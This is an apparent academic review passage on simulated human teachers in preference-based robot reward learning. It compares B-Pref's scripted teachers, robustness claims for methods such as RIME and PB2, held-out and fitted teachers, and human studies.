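Most of the comparisons use an oracle, while the circular tests use a matched teacher. A robot may learn more slowly from a matched teacher with a low β than from real people, especially when a crowd's majority vote cancels most mistakes. The simulation would then seem pessimistic, even though the matched teacher lacks people's biases.

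A researcher could separate the causes by adding a third teacher that follows the Boltzmann formula, with β adjusted so that it makes random mistakes about as often as people do. The difference in results between the oracle and this teacher would estimate the loss in performance from random mistakes, and the difference between this teacher and people would estimate the loss from everything else. None of these comparisons includes such a teacher, so they can't be used to confirm or refute a particular estimate of how much matched tests overstate performance.

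The crowd in Metcalf and colleagues' experiment is also more reliable than the person who would normally teach a robot, because someone training a robot at home doesn't have 49 others to outvote their mistakes. The gap would probably have been larger with a single person per question.

#### People and the designer's reward

These studies mostly score the robot by its built-in reward, whether a person or a program taught it, but the researchers differ in how strongly they encouraged people to adopt that reward as their goal. Kharyal and colleagues told participants that slow, controlled movements were better than fast, unstable ones, and that staying near the target was better than reaching it several times and leaving. Cao and colleagues showed participants the reward itself. The more a study helps people answer as the program does, the smaller the gap between their results and the program's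 is likely to be, and the less the study shows about people who have only their own idea of the task.

Metcalf and colleagues' experiment shows that a robot can make a mistake without its score falling. They noticed that the robot that had learned to "walk" from the crowd was actually running, because both of its feet left the ground at once. A person who wanted a walking robot would reasonably be disappointed, but the built-in reward does not penalise running. In the formula Cao and colleagues give for the walking task, the reward rises with speed up to one metre per second and then stays the same, so moving faster does not lower the score.

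The score can also penalise something that people find acceptable. In the same formula, torso height counts for three quarters of the posture part and uprightness for one quarter, with full marks for a height of 1.2 metres. If the standing task uses this formula, a robot that keeps its torso perfectly upright at 0.9 metres, with its knees bent, would score about 0.67. Someone asked to choose the clip that shows better standing might well accept that posture. The crowd's late score of 0.61 in standing could therefore reflect a more relaxed idea of standing, although the experiment doesn't confirm this.

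A gap in the built-in reward could therefore overstate or understate the harm to the people who gave the answers. The walking example suggests that the researchers should also have asked people to judge the finished robots.

In a small experiment with a physical robot arm, Luu and colleagues counted how often the arm lifted a banana or opened a drawer, so they didn't need the built-in reward. A person gave five answers for the banana and ten for the drawer. With their method, the arm lifted the banana in eight of ten attempts and opened the drawer in seven of ten. A learner that used only the person's answers succeeded in five of ten attempts at each task. Counting successes is a better measure than the built-in reward, but the differences were only three attempts for the banana and two for the drawer.

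A further limitation, which larger studies would not remove, is that researchers can compare people with an oracle only on tasks that already have a reward function. These are the tasks that need reward learning least. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Decomposition and Foresight* that no simulated teacher is available for unsolved real-world problems. They designed a study with 18 users to compare the choices that human and simulated teachers make and the behaviour that robots learn from each. Each user took part under only one condition, so every group was small.

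### Whether the ranking of methods survives

Researchers often use simulated teachers to decide which of several methods is best. For that purpose, a gap between people and an oracle wouldn't matter much if every method did worse with people by about the same amount. To check this, a study has to test at least two methods on the same task, each taught both by people and by a simulated teacher.

| Study | Methods that learned from people | Same task also tested with a program |
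|---|---|---|
| Metcalf and colleagues | One | Yes, three tasks |
| Luu and colleagues, simulated robots | One | Yes, seven collections |
| Kharyal and colleagues | Two | Yes, but only the reaching task |
| Cao and colleagues | Two | No |

Metcalf and colleagues state that their results justify using synthetic labellers to develop methods and to test which components of a method matter. Both uses involve comparing methods, or versions of one method, but people taught only one learner in their study. The results show that an oracle predicts that learner's early results well, but not that a second learner would rank the same against the first with human teachers as with an oracle. They are more cautious in their conclusion, where they call the late gap "especially concerning" and warn that findings about performance may not carry over to people.

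The reaching task in Kharyal and colleagues' study is the only direct test in the table. On that task, their method did better than an older one, RbRL, with both simulated and human ratings.

Ratings from people were a tougher test of the new method than the simulated ratings, which suited it perfectly. The method's theoretical guarantees assume that each rating covers a fixed range of returns and that the teacher never makes a mistake, which is exactly how the program assigned ratings. People's ratings met neither assumption. People chose to use between 4 and 12 rating levels and sometimes used a level for only one clip, whereas the simulated ratings had equal numbers of clips at every level.

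The new method probably kept its lead because it relies on less information about the teacher. RbRL needs to know where one rating ends and the next begins, and it pulls the predicted returns of all clips with the same rating towards a common value. The new method uses only the order of the ratings. Kharyal and colleagues also work out what happens when ratings contain errors. If c is the rating of a clip, μ its average over repeated ratings and R̂ the rank that the learner predicts, then

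average of (R̂ − c)² = (R̂ − μ)² + variance of c.

The learner can't change the variance of the ratings, so it does best by predicting their average. It therefore puts clips in the right order despite noise, unless a bias gives worse clips higher ratings on average. This calculation leaves out how errors affect which clips the learner compares during training.

Cao and colleagues' result points the same way, although less directly. Their learner did better than PEBBLE when a program answered its questions on other tasks and when people answered them on the window task. This advantage is likely to carry over to people, because a rough reward that steers the arm towards the window handle is useful whoever answers the questions. The same is true of other methods that need fewer answers for reasons unrelated to human error. A ranking from simulated teachers is less reliable when a method's advantage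 depends on an assumption about how people respond, as RtRegression's did.

Luu and colleagues' results show how easily a ranking could change. On the collection where human answers led to the largest drop, their method scored 108.1 with the oracle, second of nine, and two others scored about 103. With human answers it scored 90.8, which would have put it fifth if the other methods had kept their scores. They would probably have lost something too, so the true order with human answers is unknown. This drop was more than three times the gap between these methods, so a comparison using only the oracle can't settle which of them a person should use.

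Testing the ranking doesn't always require new human answers. When a learner chooses its questions during training, each method produces different clips and needs its own answers. But Luu and colleagues worked with fixed collections, so most of the other methods could have learned from the ten human answers already gathered for each collection, using only extra computing time. Kharyal and colleagues have published their participants' ratings, so other researchers can now make this comparison for new rating methods on the reaching and hopping tasks without recruiting anyone.

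## Testing robustness with teachers the learner does not assume

To test whether a method tolerates human error, researchers usually change the rule the simulated teacher uses to answer, leave the learner as it is, and measure how much worse the robot does. If performance drops only slightly, they describe the method as robust.

That description is incomplete without the set of teachers it refers to. A method can cope with a teacher who presses the wrong button one time in ten and still fail with one who overlooks how close the arm comes to an obstacle. For a stated set, a reader can check the claim:

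worst-case score = min over teachers in the set of score(learner, teacher).

In preference learning, the set often comes from B-Pref, the benchmark of Lee and colleagues.

### The six teachers of B-Pref

Lee and colleagues considered the oracle teacher unrealistic, so they wrote a program called SimTeacher that can also show several human habits. It handles each pair of clips in four steps:

1. It adds up the true reward in each clip. If even the better clip falls below a skip threshold, it declines to answer and the learner discards the question.
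2. If the two sums differ by less than a tie threshold, it answers that the clips are equally good. The learner records half a vote for each.
3. Otherwise it draws a preference at random from the Bradley-Terry formula with rationality constant β. The sums in this formula can favour the end of the clip. In a clip of H steps, step t has a weight of γ^(H − t), so the last step counts fully and earlier ones count less if γ is below 1.
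4. With probability ε, it reverses the preference.

The benchmark uses six versions of this program. Each flawed version changes one setting of the oracle, so researchers can see the effect of each flaw separately.

| Teacher | Change from the oracle | Can a Bradley-Terry learner represent it? | Can it regularly prefer the worse clip? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oracle | None | In the limit | No |
| Stoc (stochastic) | β = 1 | Exactly | No |
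| Mistake | Reverses 10% of answers | No | No |
| Skip | Declines if both clips are poor | In the limit | No |
| Equal | Declares close pairs tied | No | No |
| Myopic | γ = 0.9 | No | Yes |

With clips of 50 steps, Myopic gives 65% of the total weight to the last ten steps and only 7% to the first 25.

The built-in rewards of different tasks have different scales, so a fixed threshold would be strict in one task and lax in another. Lee and colleagues therefore tie the thresholds of Skip and Equal to the robot's current ability:

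threshold = 0.1 × (steps in a clip ÷ steps in an episode) × average return of the current robot.

Equal's threshold for a tie is a tenth of what the robot earns in an average clip. If the robot earns 400 in an episode of 1,000 steps, a clip of 50 steps earns 20 on average, and Equal treats two clips as tied when they differ by less than 2. Lee and colleagues did not adjust Stoc in this way. They set β = 1 in every task, so Stoc gives the right answer 62% of the time when the gap is half a point and 99% of the time when it is five points. How noisy Stoc is therefore depends on the scale of the task's reward.

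B-Pref tested two algorithms, PEBBLE and an updated version of Christiano and colleagues' method, on two walking tasks and two robot-arm tasks. Both learned fairly well from the simulated teachers Oracle, Skip and Equal but often did badly with Stoc and Mistake. Label smoothing, which treats each firm answer as 95% certain instead of 100%, hardly reduced the damage from mistakes.

On harder tasks, such as teaching a four-legged robot to walk, Skip and Equal led to better results than the oracle. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024) later found the same pattern in *RIME*. In their experiments, PEBBLE's average return on this task was 620 with the oracle, 743 with Equal and 776 with Skip, although the five runs per teacher varied widely. Metcalf and colleagues attributed the early success of human answers to the oracle declaring no ties, and that explanation probably applies here too.

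### What these teachers can reveal

The learner in Lee and colleagues' experiments assumes the Bradley-Terry model with β = 1 and an ordinary sum of rewards. The Stoc teacher answers by the same rule, so it is a matched teacher if the learner's network can express the true reward. Its poor results therefore come from random answers, not from a wrong human model.

Oracle nearly matches the learner's model too, and so does Skip, which gives the oracle's answers to a smaller selection of questions.

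For the other three teachers, small examples show that no reward function reproduces the answers. Suppose clips A, B and C have returns of 3, 2 and 1. The Mistake teacher prefers A to B, B to C and A to C, each 90% of the time. In the Bradley-Terry model, the log odds for A over C are the sum of the log odds for the two neighbouring pairs, so a learner that matches 90% for those pairs must predict 98.8% for A over C. If it asks all three questions equally often, it predicts about 84% for the neighbouring pairs and 96% for A over C.

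The Equal teacher can rate A and B as tied, and B and C as tied, yet clearly prefer A to C. The learner's model can't reproduce this, because it adds the log odds of the first two comparisons to get the third, and both are zero. If two clips contain the same good step and the same bad step in opposite orders, the learner's reward sums are identical and it must predict 50%, but the Myopic teacher always prefers the clip that ends with the good step.

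How much a teacher harmed learning did not depend on whether the learner's model could describe it. The model describes Stoc exactly, yet Stoc was one of the two most harmful teachers. It can't describe Equal, which sometimes did better than the oracle. Stoc and Mistake both give wrong answers at random, so the benchmark's main result concerns noise and is little evidence of how much a wrong human model harms learning. Cheng and colleagues' results fit this reading. More answers would not remove a bias, but when 30% of the answers were wrong, doubling the number of answers raised their method's success rate at pressing a button from 39% to 80%.

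When they state a preference between two clips, five of the six B-Pref teachers pick the one with the higher return at least half the time. The exception is Myopic, which can regularly prefer the worse clip when the better one ends badly. The forgetful teacher from the crowded-table example, who overlooks clearance half the time, can also prefer the worse clip more than half the time. If one clip is 1.5 units faster and the other has one more unit of clearance, the second is better by half a point, but this teacher picks the first about 60% of the time. A method can do well with all six B-Pref teachers without ever being tested with a teacher like this.

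### Robustness claims that rest on B-Pref

#### A filter for wrong answers

Cheng and colleagues designed their method, RIME, for the Mistake teacher. The learner checks each recorded answer against its current predictions and leaves out answers whose predicted probability is too low. If the probability is below one in a thousand, the learner reverses the answer and uses it.

A theorem justifies using a loss threshold to separate correct answers from reversed ones. If every correct answer has a loss of at most ρ, every reversed answer has a loss of at least −ln(1 − e^(−ρ)). For ρ = 0.1 this minimum is 2.35, so a threshold between 0.1 and 2.35 separates the two.

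The theorem's separation of correct from reversed answers depends on the learner being confident about every correct answer. When two clips are nearly equal, the learner predicts about 50%, and either answer has a loss of 0.69. The limit for correct answers must then be at least 0.69, which lowers the minimum for reversed answers to 0.69, so the theorem no longer separates them. Stoc gives many such uncertain answers, and Cheng and colleagues left it out of their tests. A consistent bias would be worse, because once the learner has picked it up, it assigns the correct answers a low probability and may discard them.

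Cheng and colleagues averaged results with the Mistake teacher over five error rates up to 30%. RIME did better than PEBBLE on five of six tasks and about as well on the sixth. When they kept the number of answers constant, RIME's return on the two-legged walking task fell from 909 at a 10% error rate to 806 at 20% and 493 at 30%. RIME also had the highest average over the Oracle, Equal, Skip and Myopic teachers on each of four tasks, though on one of them every method succeeded almost every time. Cheng and colleagues conclude that good performance with several simulated teachers gives RIME a better chance with real ones.

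They then tried real teachers, five students with no background in robotics, who gave 100 answers to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the answers were wrong according to a reward function that experts had written for the task. The robot still learned to do several backflips in a row, and RIME did much better than PEBBLE.

This is encouraging for RIME, but it doesn't fit the Mistake teacher. If a teacher reverses 40% of answers at random, each answer carries at most 0.03 bits, so 100 answers carry at most about three bits, enough to pick one candidate out of eight. A robot is unlikely to learn a backflip from so little information. More likely, many of the students' errors were on nearly equal pairs, or the students had their own consistent idea of a good backflip. A simulated teacher can therefore have the right error rate and be a poor model of the people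 it replaces.

#### Clips that are easier to tell apart

Driss, Davey and Akrour (2025), in *PB2*, train three robots at once and reward two of them for behaving in recognisably different ways. Their aim is to give people pairs of clips that are easy to distinguish. They note that their simulated teacher does not use the Bradley-Terry formula to generate answers, so the test is not fully matched. It prefers the clip with the higher return, but answers at random if

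|R(A) − R(B)| < ε · max(R(A), R(B)),

where R is the return of a clip and ε is 0, 0.05 or 0.1.

Driss and colleagues call their teacher the Equal teacher, but it tosses a coin where Equal declares a tie. The learner's expected loss is the same either way, because a fair coin averages to half a vote for each clip. With few answers, however, the coin tosses add sampling error. In the two-legged walking task, the learner received only 100 answers. With ε = 0.1, the new method earned a return of about 750, compared with about 400 for QPA, the strongest existing method, and 350 for PEBBLE. Without random answers, the new method and QPA did about equally well across the walking and running tasks.

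This kind of noise suits the method, since the robots produce varied clips and the teacher makes errors only on clips with similar returns. But a person can't see the return. Someone may find it easy to choose between two clips that look alike except for one stumble, and hard to choose between a fast, wobbly walk and a slow, steady one. Clips that look more different could therefore make people's answers less consistent. Driss and colleagues did not test the method with people, which is the only way to find out whether it makes questions easier.

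Lee and colleagues' results also suggest that easy questions are not always the most useful. On the four-legged robot, methods that ask about uncertain pairs received more ties from the Equal teacher than random questions did, but still trained better robots.

#### A reward that the answers cannot damage

Cao and colleagues built a learner that uses people's answers to correct a rough reward, and tested it with noisy teachers on the button-pressing task. When the teacher reversed 10% of its answers, a learner without the rough reward succeeded in 16% of attempts, while one with a hand-written rough reward succeeded in 99%. With 15% reversed, the success rates fell to 2% and 46%.

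The advantage is plausible because wrong answers leave the rough reward intact, but it might not extend to a biased teacher. In another experiment, Cao and colleagues gave the learner a rough reward with the opposite sign, and it still reached a success rate of 100% by learning from accurate answers to invert that reward. Consistently biased answers could probably override a good rough reward in the same way.

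The baseline figure of 16% also shows that an error rate means little on its own. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, PEBBLE succeeded in 93% of attempts at the button task when the teacher reversed 10% of its answers. Cao and colleagues used a different algorithm, MRN, as the baseline in that part of their test. They used PEBBLE as the baseline for the Stoc teacher. A claim that a method fails when 10% of answers are wrong holds only for the algorithm, number of questions and length of training tested.

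#### Errors that cancel across users

Researchers still build on these teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that groups users with similar tastes and trains one policy per group. Thirty simulated users rate clips as good or bad, each with their own weights on three qualities, including posture and steadiness of direction.

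To make their scripted users more realistic, Kim and colleagues pick one of the five flawed B-Pref habits to apply to each rating. This alters 16% or 28% of the ratings, depending on the setting. They remark that researchers often add such noise to make studies with scripted users more credible. With this noise, their method kept most of its advantage over the alternatives.

Because the program picks a new habit for every rating, its errors are nearly independent, and a method that pools ratings from many users can average them out. Pooling would not remove errors caused by a habit that many users share. A person who judges clips by their endings will probably do so in every rating, and others may do the same.

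### Held-out teachers

In these studies, the method and the teacher's errors often come from the same source, even when the teacher doesn't follow the learner's formula. A held-out teacher avoids this. Its response rule lies outside the family that the learner assumes, and nobody used the teacher to design or tune the learner.

Whether a teacher is held out depends on the learner. Mistake is outside the Bradley-Terry family, but it isn't held out for RIME, because Cheng and colleagues built RIME around it. It isn't held out for a learner with an error rate in its human model either. Such a learner predicts

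P(A over B) = ε + (1 − 2ε) · P_BT(A over B),

where P_BT is the Bradley-Terry probability, and it can approximate Mistake arbitrarily well. Christiano and colleagues' learner already assumed a 10% chance of a random answer in 2017. For RIME, Equal and Myopic come closest to the definition, so its results with those two teachers are better evidence of robustness than its results with Mistake.

Researchers on spoken dialogue systems, such as automated telephone services, faced the same problem earlier because they trained and tested their systems on simulated callers. In *Effects of the User Model on Simulation-Based Learning of Dialogue Strategies*, Schatzmann and colleagues (2005) trained strategies on different simulated users and tested them both on the user they were trained with and on others. A strategy trained with a crude simulated user could look good when tested on that user but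 fail with a more sophisticated one. Schatzmann and colleagues therefore questioned the common practice of training and testing on a single user model.

A similar test for reward learning could work as follows:

1. State which people the claim is about, and choose several teachers that depart from the learner's model in ways such people might.
2. Fix and publish the teachers' settings before tuning the learner, and tune it only on other teachers.
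3. Test every learner with every teacher, using the same true rewards and number of questions. Learners that choose their own questions must do so afresh with each teacher.
4. Include a matched teacher for each learner and, where possible, a matched learner for each teacher.
5. Report the whole table, the worst score of each learner and any change in the ranking of learners.

In the crowded-table example, the true reward gives clearance twice the weight of speed. Three learners ask a very large number of questions, each comparing clips that differ only in speed or only in clearance. Each entry in the results table is the learned clearance weight divided by the learned speed weight, so the correct value is 2.

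| Learner's human model | Bradley-Terry teacher | Teacher with 10% of answers reversed | Forgetful teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 2 | 1.82 | 0.80 |
| Bradley-Terry with 10% of answers reversed | 2.81 | 2 | 0.79 |
| Overlooks clearance half the time | No limit | No limit | 2 |

Each learner is perfect with its own teacher, but the one built for a forgetful teacher does worst when the teacher doesn't forget. It assumes people answer clearance questions correctly at most 75% of the time, so when a teacher gets 80% or 88% right, it raises the clearance weight without limit. The robot would then never give up any clearance for speed.

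Comparing a learner's scores across teachers shows how much its matched test overstates its performance. Comparing learners on the same teacher shows whether a low score is due to the learner. If even the learner that uses the teacher's rule does badly, as can happen with Stoc and few questions, the teacher's answers contain too little information and a better human model wouldn't help.

#### Changes in the ranking

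Cheng and colleagues' results show why the ranking needs checking. They tested SURF, RUNE and MRN, which other researchers had developed to learn from fewer answers than PEBBLE. When the Mistake teacher supplied the answers, PEBBLE had a higher average than all three on all six tasks. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the pursuit of efficiency made these algorithms depend too much on accurate answers.

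Milder teachers also changed how MRN compared with PEBBLE. With the oracle, MRN was ahead on the four-legged robot (683 against 620) and on a task in which an arm hammers in a screw (67% against 37%). With each of Equal, Skip and Myopic, PEBBLE was ahead on both tasks. Any one of these six reversals could be chance, because Cheng and colleagues ran each combination only five times and results varied greatly between runs, but all six are in the same direction. On the two-legged walking task, MRN stayed ahead with all four teachers.

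An average over teachers can hide such changes, and it depends on how many teachers of each kind a researcher includes. The worst score doesn't have this problem, but it depends on a single teacher. On the four-legged robot, the worst scores over these four teachers were 526 for MRN, 620 for PEBBLE and 678 for RIME.

### Candidate teachers

Useful held-out teachers would each break a different assumption, as in these examples:

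| Teacher | Assumption it breaks |
|---|---|
| Overlooks a feature, always or only when something else stands out | People notice everything that matters to them |
| Judges clips by regret | People compare total rewards |
| Considers only some of the available options | People know all their options |
| Repeats the same mistake in the same situation | Errors are independent |
| Confuses clips of similar value | Errors are equally likely on every question |
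| Becomes careless after many questions | Behaviour stays constant |
| Cares about something missing from the built-in reward | The designer's reward covers what people want |

Laidlaw and Dragan's *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (2022) provides a ready-made model of a teacher that repeats its mistakes. Standard Boltzmann choice draws a new random error for every action, whereas their model draws a whole policy, a complete set of habits that the simulated person follows throughout. Better policies are more likely to be drawn. They found that the model predicted people's behaviour about as well as models trained to imitate people, while using far less data.

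A hypothetical person passes the same fork in a corridor ten times and turns right every time. The learner starts with even odds on which branch the person prefers. If it assumes that people take their preferred branch 70% of the time, with an independent error on each pass, the ten turns make the odds about 4,800 to 1 in favour of the right. But if 30% of people have a habit of taking the branch they like less, ten turns give no more evidence than one, and the odds should be about 2.3 to 1. Adding more independent errors to a simulation would never expose this overconfidence.

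*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* simulates confusion between similar clips by adding random error to their underlying rewards before comparing them, so most wrong answers occur when the clips have similar rewards. This is a weak test of a Bradley-Terry learner, which expects almost the same pattern of errors. It would be a more demanding test than the Mistake teacher for a filter like RIME's, which works best when the learner is sure of every correct answer.

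### Is the choice of teachers arbitrary?

Any list of teachers reflects somebody's judgement, and a researcher could choose ones that make a method look good. But a matched test also uses a chosen teacher, the one most favourable to the learner. A published list at least lets critics see which teachers are missing and add them. It would be better still if someone other than the method's developers chose the teachers, since researchers gradually start designing for a fixed public set like B-Pref.

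Every method fails if the teacher is extreme enough. A teacher who always prefers the worse clip gives exactly the same answers as an oracle whose true reward has the opposite sign. Without other information, no learner can succeed with both, so including this teacher would make the worst-case score useless for comparing methods. A teacher who answers completely at random has the same effect.

Researchers can keep the set of teachers reasonable by leaving out any teacher from which a learner learns nothing even when it knows the teacher's rule. They can also rule out the contrary teacher by asking real people a few questions with obvious answers. For the remaining teachers, they can vary the strength of each error and report the strength at which the method fails, as Cheng and colleagues did for random mistakes.

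In the crowded-table example, a Bradley-Terry learner that asks single-feature questions ranks speed above clearance once the teacher overlooks clearance more than 39% of the time. Random reversals never produce this ranking as long as they affect fewer than half of the answers. Researchers would still need to measure how often real people overlook clearance to know whether they pass the 39% threshold.

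### Errors that the simulated teachers share

Testing with more teachers helps only if they don't all make the same error. The six B-Pref teachers start from the same reward function, written by the designer of the task. If that function leaves out something people care about, all six teachers leave it out, so their agreement isn't evidence that the omission is harmless.

Metcalf and colleagues' robot, for example, ran instead of walking. None of the six simulated teachers would have corrected this, whatever their error rates, because the built-in reward does not penalise running.

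Kim and colleagues' simulated users are more varied, since each combines the three qualities with different weights. The researchers don't give the learner these qualities, so it has to learn what matters from the ratings. But they defined all three themselves and also use them to score the result. No simulated user cares about anything else, such as a noisy gait.

One remedy is to vary the hidden reward as well as the response rule. For the walking task, an experimenter could add a penalty to the reward for moments when both feet leave the ground, then use this extended reward both to generate the teacher's answers and to score the robot. Different research groups could also write the teachers separately, which would make shared omissions less likely, though groups that rely on the same simulator and literature would still have much in common.

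Simulation alone can't show which omissions matter, a limitation Cheng and colleagues acknowledge in their work. Their method did well with all five B-Pref teachers they tried, but they call for simulated errors that more closely resemble those of real people.

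## Simulated teachers fitted to human answers

A researcher can give a simulated teacher more realistic errors by estimating its response rule from recorded human answers instead of inventing one. Lindner and El-Assady (2022), in *Humans are not Boltzmann Distributions*, call B-Pref a promising step but point out that it uses neither human data nor the psychological research on biases.

### How to build one

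A researcher could build a fitted teacher as follows:

1. Collect answers from people whose reward function the researcher knows, and record the question, the person and the point in the session.
2. Choose a response model that can describe habits the learner's human model leaves out.
3. Fit the model to the answers.
4. Check its predictions on people and questions left out of the fit.
5. Give the fitted model a new true reward, let it answer a learner's questions, and score the robot by that reward.

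The fit is reward learning in reverse. A learner fixes the human model and searches for the reward, whereas here the reward stays fixed and the researcher searches for the human model:

fitted φ = the φ that minimises Σ −ln P_φ(answer | question, known reward).

In the crowded-table example, φ could contain β and the chance of overlooking clearance. A model with a few such parameters needs little data but can describe only the habits the researcher thought of. A neural network can learn other habits, but it needs more answers and may behave oddly on questions unlike those it was trained on.

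The strength of this check depends on which answers the researcher leaves out of the fitting. Predicting a few extra answers from the same people is easy. Leaving out every answer from some people tests whether the model describes anyone else. Leaving out whole reward functions matters just as much, because the simulated teacher will later answer for rewards that no participant had.

The check also needs a ceiling, because people's inconsistency limits how well any model can predict their answers. If people give the same answer 80% of the time when they see a question twice, and all the questions are equally hard, even a perfect model would predict only about 89% of the answers.

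### Ten people playing Lunar Lander

Hong and colleagues built a fitted teacher to test whether their bound on the reward error would still be a useful guide when the bias came from real people. They returned to Lunar Lander, simplified the controls so that people could play it, and recorded flights by ten people. They then used behaviour cloning to train a single policy on all the flights, so that it learned to predict which control a player would use in a given situation. This policy gave the demonstrations in place of people.

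The learner again had to infer the position of the landing pad. This task avoids a serious difficulty, because the researchers knew where the pad was and could safely assume that the players wanted to land on it.

The players tended to misjudge gravity. When the pad was off to one side, they often crashed before moving far enough across, and Hong and colleagues saw this in the clone's flights too. A learner that assumes near-perfect play would probably conclude that the pad was closer to the middle than it was.

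Hong and colleagues then improved the learner's human model in small steps:

learner's model = α × clone + (1 − α) × near-optimal player.

At α = 0 the learner assumes the teacher plays near-perfectly, and at α = 1 it assumes the teacher plays like the clone. As α rose, the model diverged less from the teacher and the error in the inferred position fell. The researchers see this as a hopeful sign that better human models will improve reward inference in real problems.

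Part of this result was certain in advance, because the divergence of such a mixture from the clone can only fall as α rises, and it reaches zero at α = 1. The teacher and the learner's model are then the same clone, so the test is matched, and only sampling error can remain if the flights identify the pad's position. Hong and colleagues assume throughout that the data identify the reward.

The reward error did not have to fall smoothly between the two ends, so the fact that it did is real evidence. But the route was easy because the learner's model always contained the teacher's exact rule as a component, and someone improving a model of real people has no such rule to add.

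Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in a companion experiment. They kept the learner's model at near-perfect play and moved the teacher from there towards the clone, so the learner's model did not depend on the recorded flights. The reward error again stayed small when the divergence was small, which supports their view that ordinary human biases are less dangerous than their worst-case construction.

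However, the ten players were all members of AI research groups at Berkeley, and the clone blends them into one average player. The researchers show pictures of the clone's flights but don't report testing it on players left out of the fit. The learner had to find only one number, as in their simulations.

### Separating reward from bias

Few wishes are as easy to see as a landing pad. If a researcher doesn't know what people want, their answers alone cannot show how they err. In the crowded-table example, people pick the clip with more clearance 69% of the time. All of these explanations fit that figure, if speed has a weight of 1:

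| Clearance weight | Chance of overlooking clearance | Picks the clip with more clearance | Picks the faster clip over the one with more clearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0% | 69% | 55% |
| 1 | 18% | 69% | 54% |
| 2 | 50% | 69% | 50% |
| 3 | 58% | 69% | 47% |

With thousands of trade-off questions, a researcher could use the last column to tell these explanations apart, but only if people have no flaw other than overlooking clearance at random. If the researcher allows for other flaws, more combinations of reward and bias will fit the trade-off answers too.

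Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) that a person's behaviour alone cannot identify their reward, even with unlimited data. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues give a short version of the proof in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019). A person's planner is the procedure that turns their reward into behaviour. For any recorded behaviour, we can define a planner that produces exactly that behaviour whatever the reward is. Every possible reward, paired with this planner, fits the record perfectly, so the record cannot rule any of them out.

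This planner is absurd, but less absurd ones also cause problems. For example, a contrary teacher behaves like an oracle with the opposite reward. Observing the same person in many tasks doesn't help, because both explanations hold in every task. As the paper's title says, a preference for simple explanations isn't enough either, in this case because the two explanations are almost equally simple.

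Chan and colleagues gave this as one reason for simulating people in their study of planning biases. The other was that researchers can't assign a particular bias to a participant. The team considered asking participants to state their reward functions, then comparing the statements with their behaviour. But biases could affect the statements too, and if the experimenters were wrong about those biases, they would not find out.

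So a researcher has to add an assumption. Shah and colleagues tried assuming that people plan nearly optimally, and tried assuming that the researcher knows the reward in some of the tasks. The second assumption matches how a fitted teacher is built. They trained a neural network to imitate the planner on 7,000 policies with known rewards, then used it to infer the rewards behind another 1,000. Averaged over twelve kinds of simulated people, a robot using the inferred rewards earned 90% of the possible reward. It earned 80% when the same network was trained to imitate Boltzmann-rational people instead.

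An exact planning formula that assumed people were nearly rational did better than the trained network for all six kinds of people who made no random errors, but worse for five of the six kinds who did. The study needed far more data than people could supply, because it used 7,000 policies, each covering a whole 14-by-14 grid.

Another result from this study shows that choosing a fitted teacher by how well it predicts behaviour can favour the wrong one. In one version, the network learned the planner and the rewards together, with no known rewards and no initial training on optimal behaviour. It predicted a perfectly rational person's moves in new grids 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the version that had known rewards. Yet its inferred rewards earned the robot only 3% of the possible reward. This figure was the same for all twelve kinds of people, which suggests that the inferred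 rewards hardly depended on the demonstrations.

### Teaching people a reward first

Researchers can collect human answers with a known reward by teaching people what to value. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). They used the delivery game from Knox and colleagues' earlier study, in which a van has to reach its destination without hitting a sheep. Participants learned the rules by driving the van on practice maps that each taught one or two rules, then compared pairs of short paths.

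The researchers know the points behind every answer, so these data are suitable for fitting a response model. They published the answers but did not build a simulated teacher from them.

The approach depends on participants adopting the taught reward. Suppose a researcher teaches people that clearance is worth two points and speed one, and they then pick the clip with more clearance 69% of the time. The researcher concludes that they overlook clearance half the time. But if they only half accepted the lesson and value clearance at 1.5 points, they actually overlook it 40% of the time, and the simulated teacher fitted to their answers would overlook it more often than they do.

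Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues guarded against this with a questionnaire about the game. They also removed anyone who ever preferred a path that ended in a sheep to one that did not. These checks removed 19 of 49 people in one experiment and 33 of 60 in another. The checks make it more believable that the remaining people answered according to the reward they were taught, but they also remove some of the mistakes that a fitted teacher should reproduce. Someone who understood the game but slipped on 5% of questions would have a 23% chance of being excluded after five comparisons with a sheep in one path. A teacher fitted to the remaining answers would therefore describe people who were unusually attentive or lucky.

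The rewards taught to participants are also simpler than most real ones. Participants in the game could add up points, but nobody has a list of points for how a robot should clear a table. People may make different mistakes when they also have to work out what they want.

### Training people to fit the model

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues collected these answers in an attempt to make people answer as the human model assumes, rather than to adjust the model to people. They tried this with both the summed-reward model and Knox and colleagues' regret model.

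They tried showing participants each path's score, teaching them to calculate it, and changing the wording of the question. For example, "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" was meant to encourage people to judge by summed reward, while "Which path reflects better decision-making?" was meant to encourage them to judge by regret. A control group in each experiment got no scores, training or special wording.

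| What changed | Target model | People (changed / control) | Were answers closer to the model? | Was the learned reward better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores on screen | Summed reward | 39 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Scores on screen | Regret | 43 / 42 | Yes | Yes |
| Training | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | No, worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
| Training, then a different game | Summed reward | 10 / 10 | Yes | Yes |
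| Training, then a different game | Regret | 10 / 10 | No difference | Yes |
| Wording | Summed reward | 9 / 9 | Yes, slightly | Yes |
| Wording | Regret | 9 / 9 | Not significantly | Yes |

The last column compares how often rewards learned from batches of answers led to nearly optimal driving. The researchers made this comparison from graphs, without a significance test. The rows with ten or fewer people per group are weak evidence, because repeatedly regrouping the same 500 answers into new batches does not add people. In the different game, training people to judge by regret improved the learned reward without bringing their answers closer to the model, so something else must explain the improvement, possibly chance.

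The researchers suspect that calculating regret tired people. Those taught to do it reported more difficulty concentrating than those taught to add up rewards. The control group's answers in the second game already fitted the regret model better than the trained group's answers fitted the summed-reward model.

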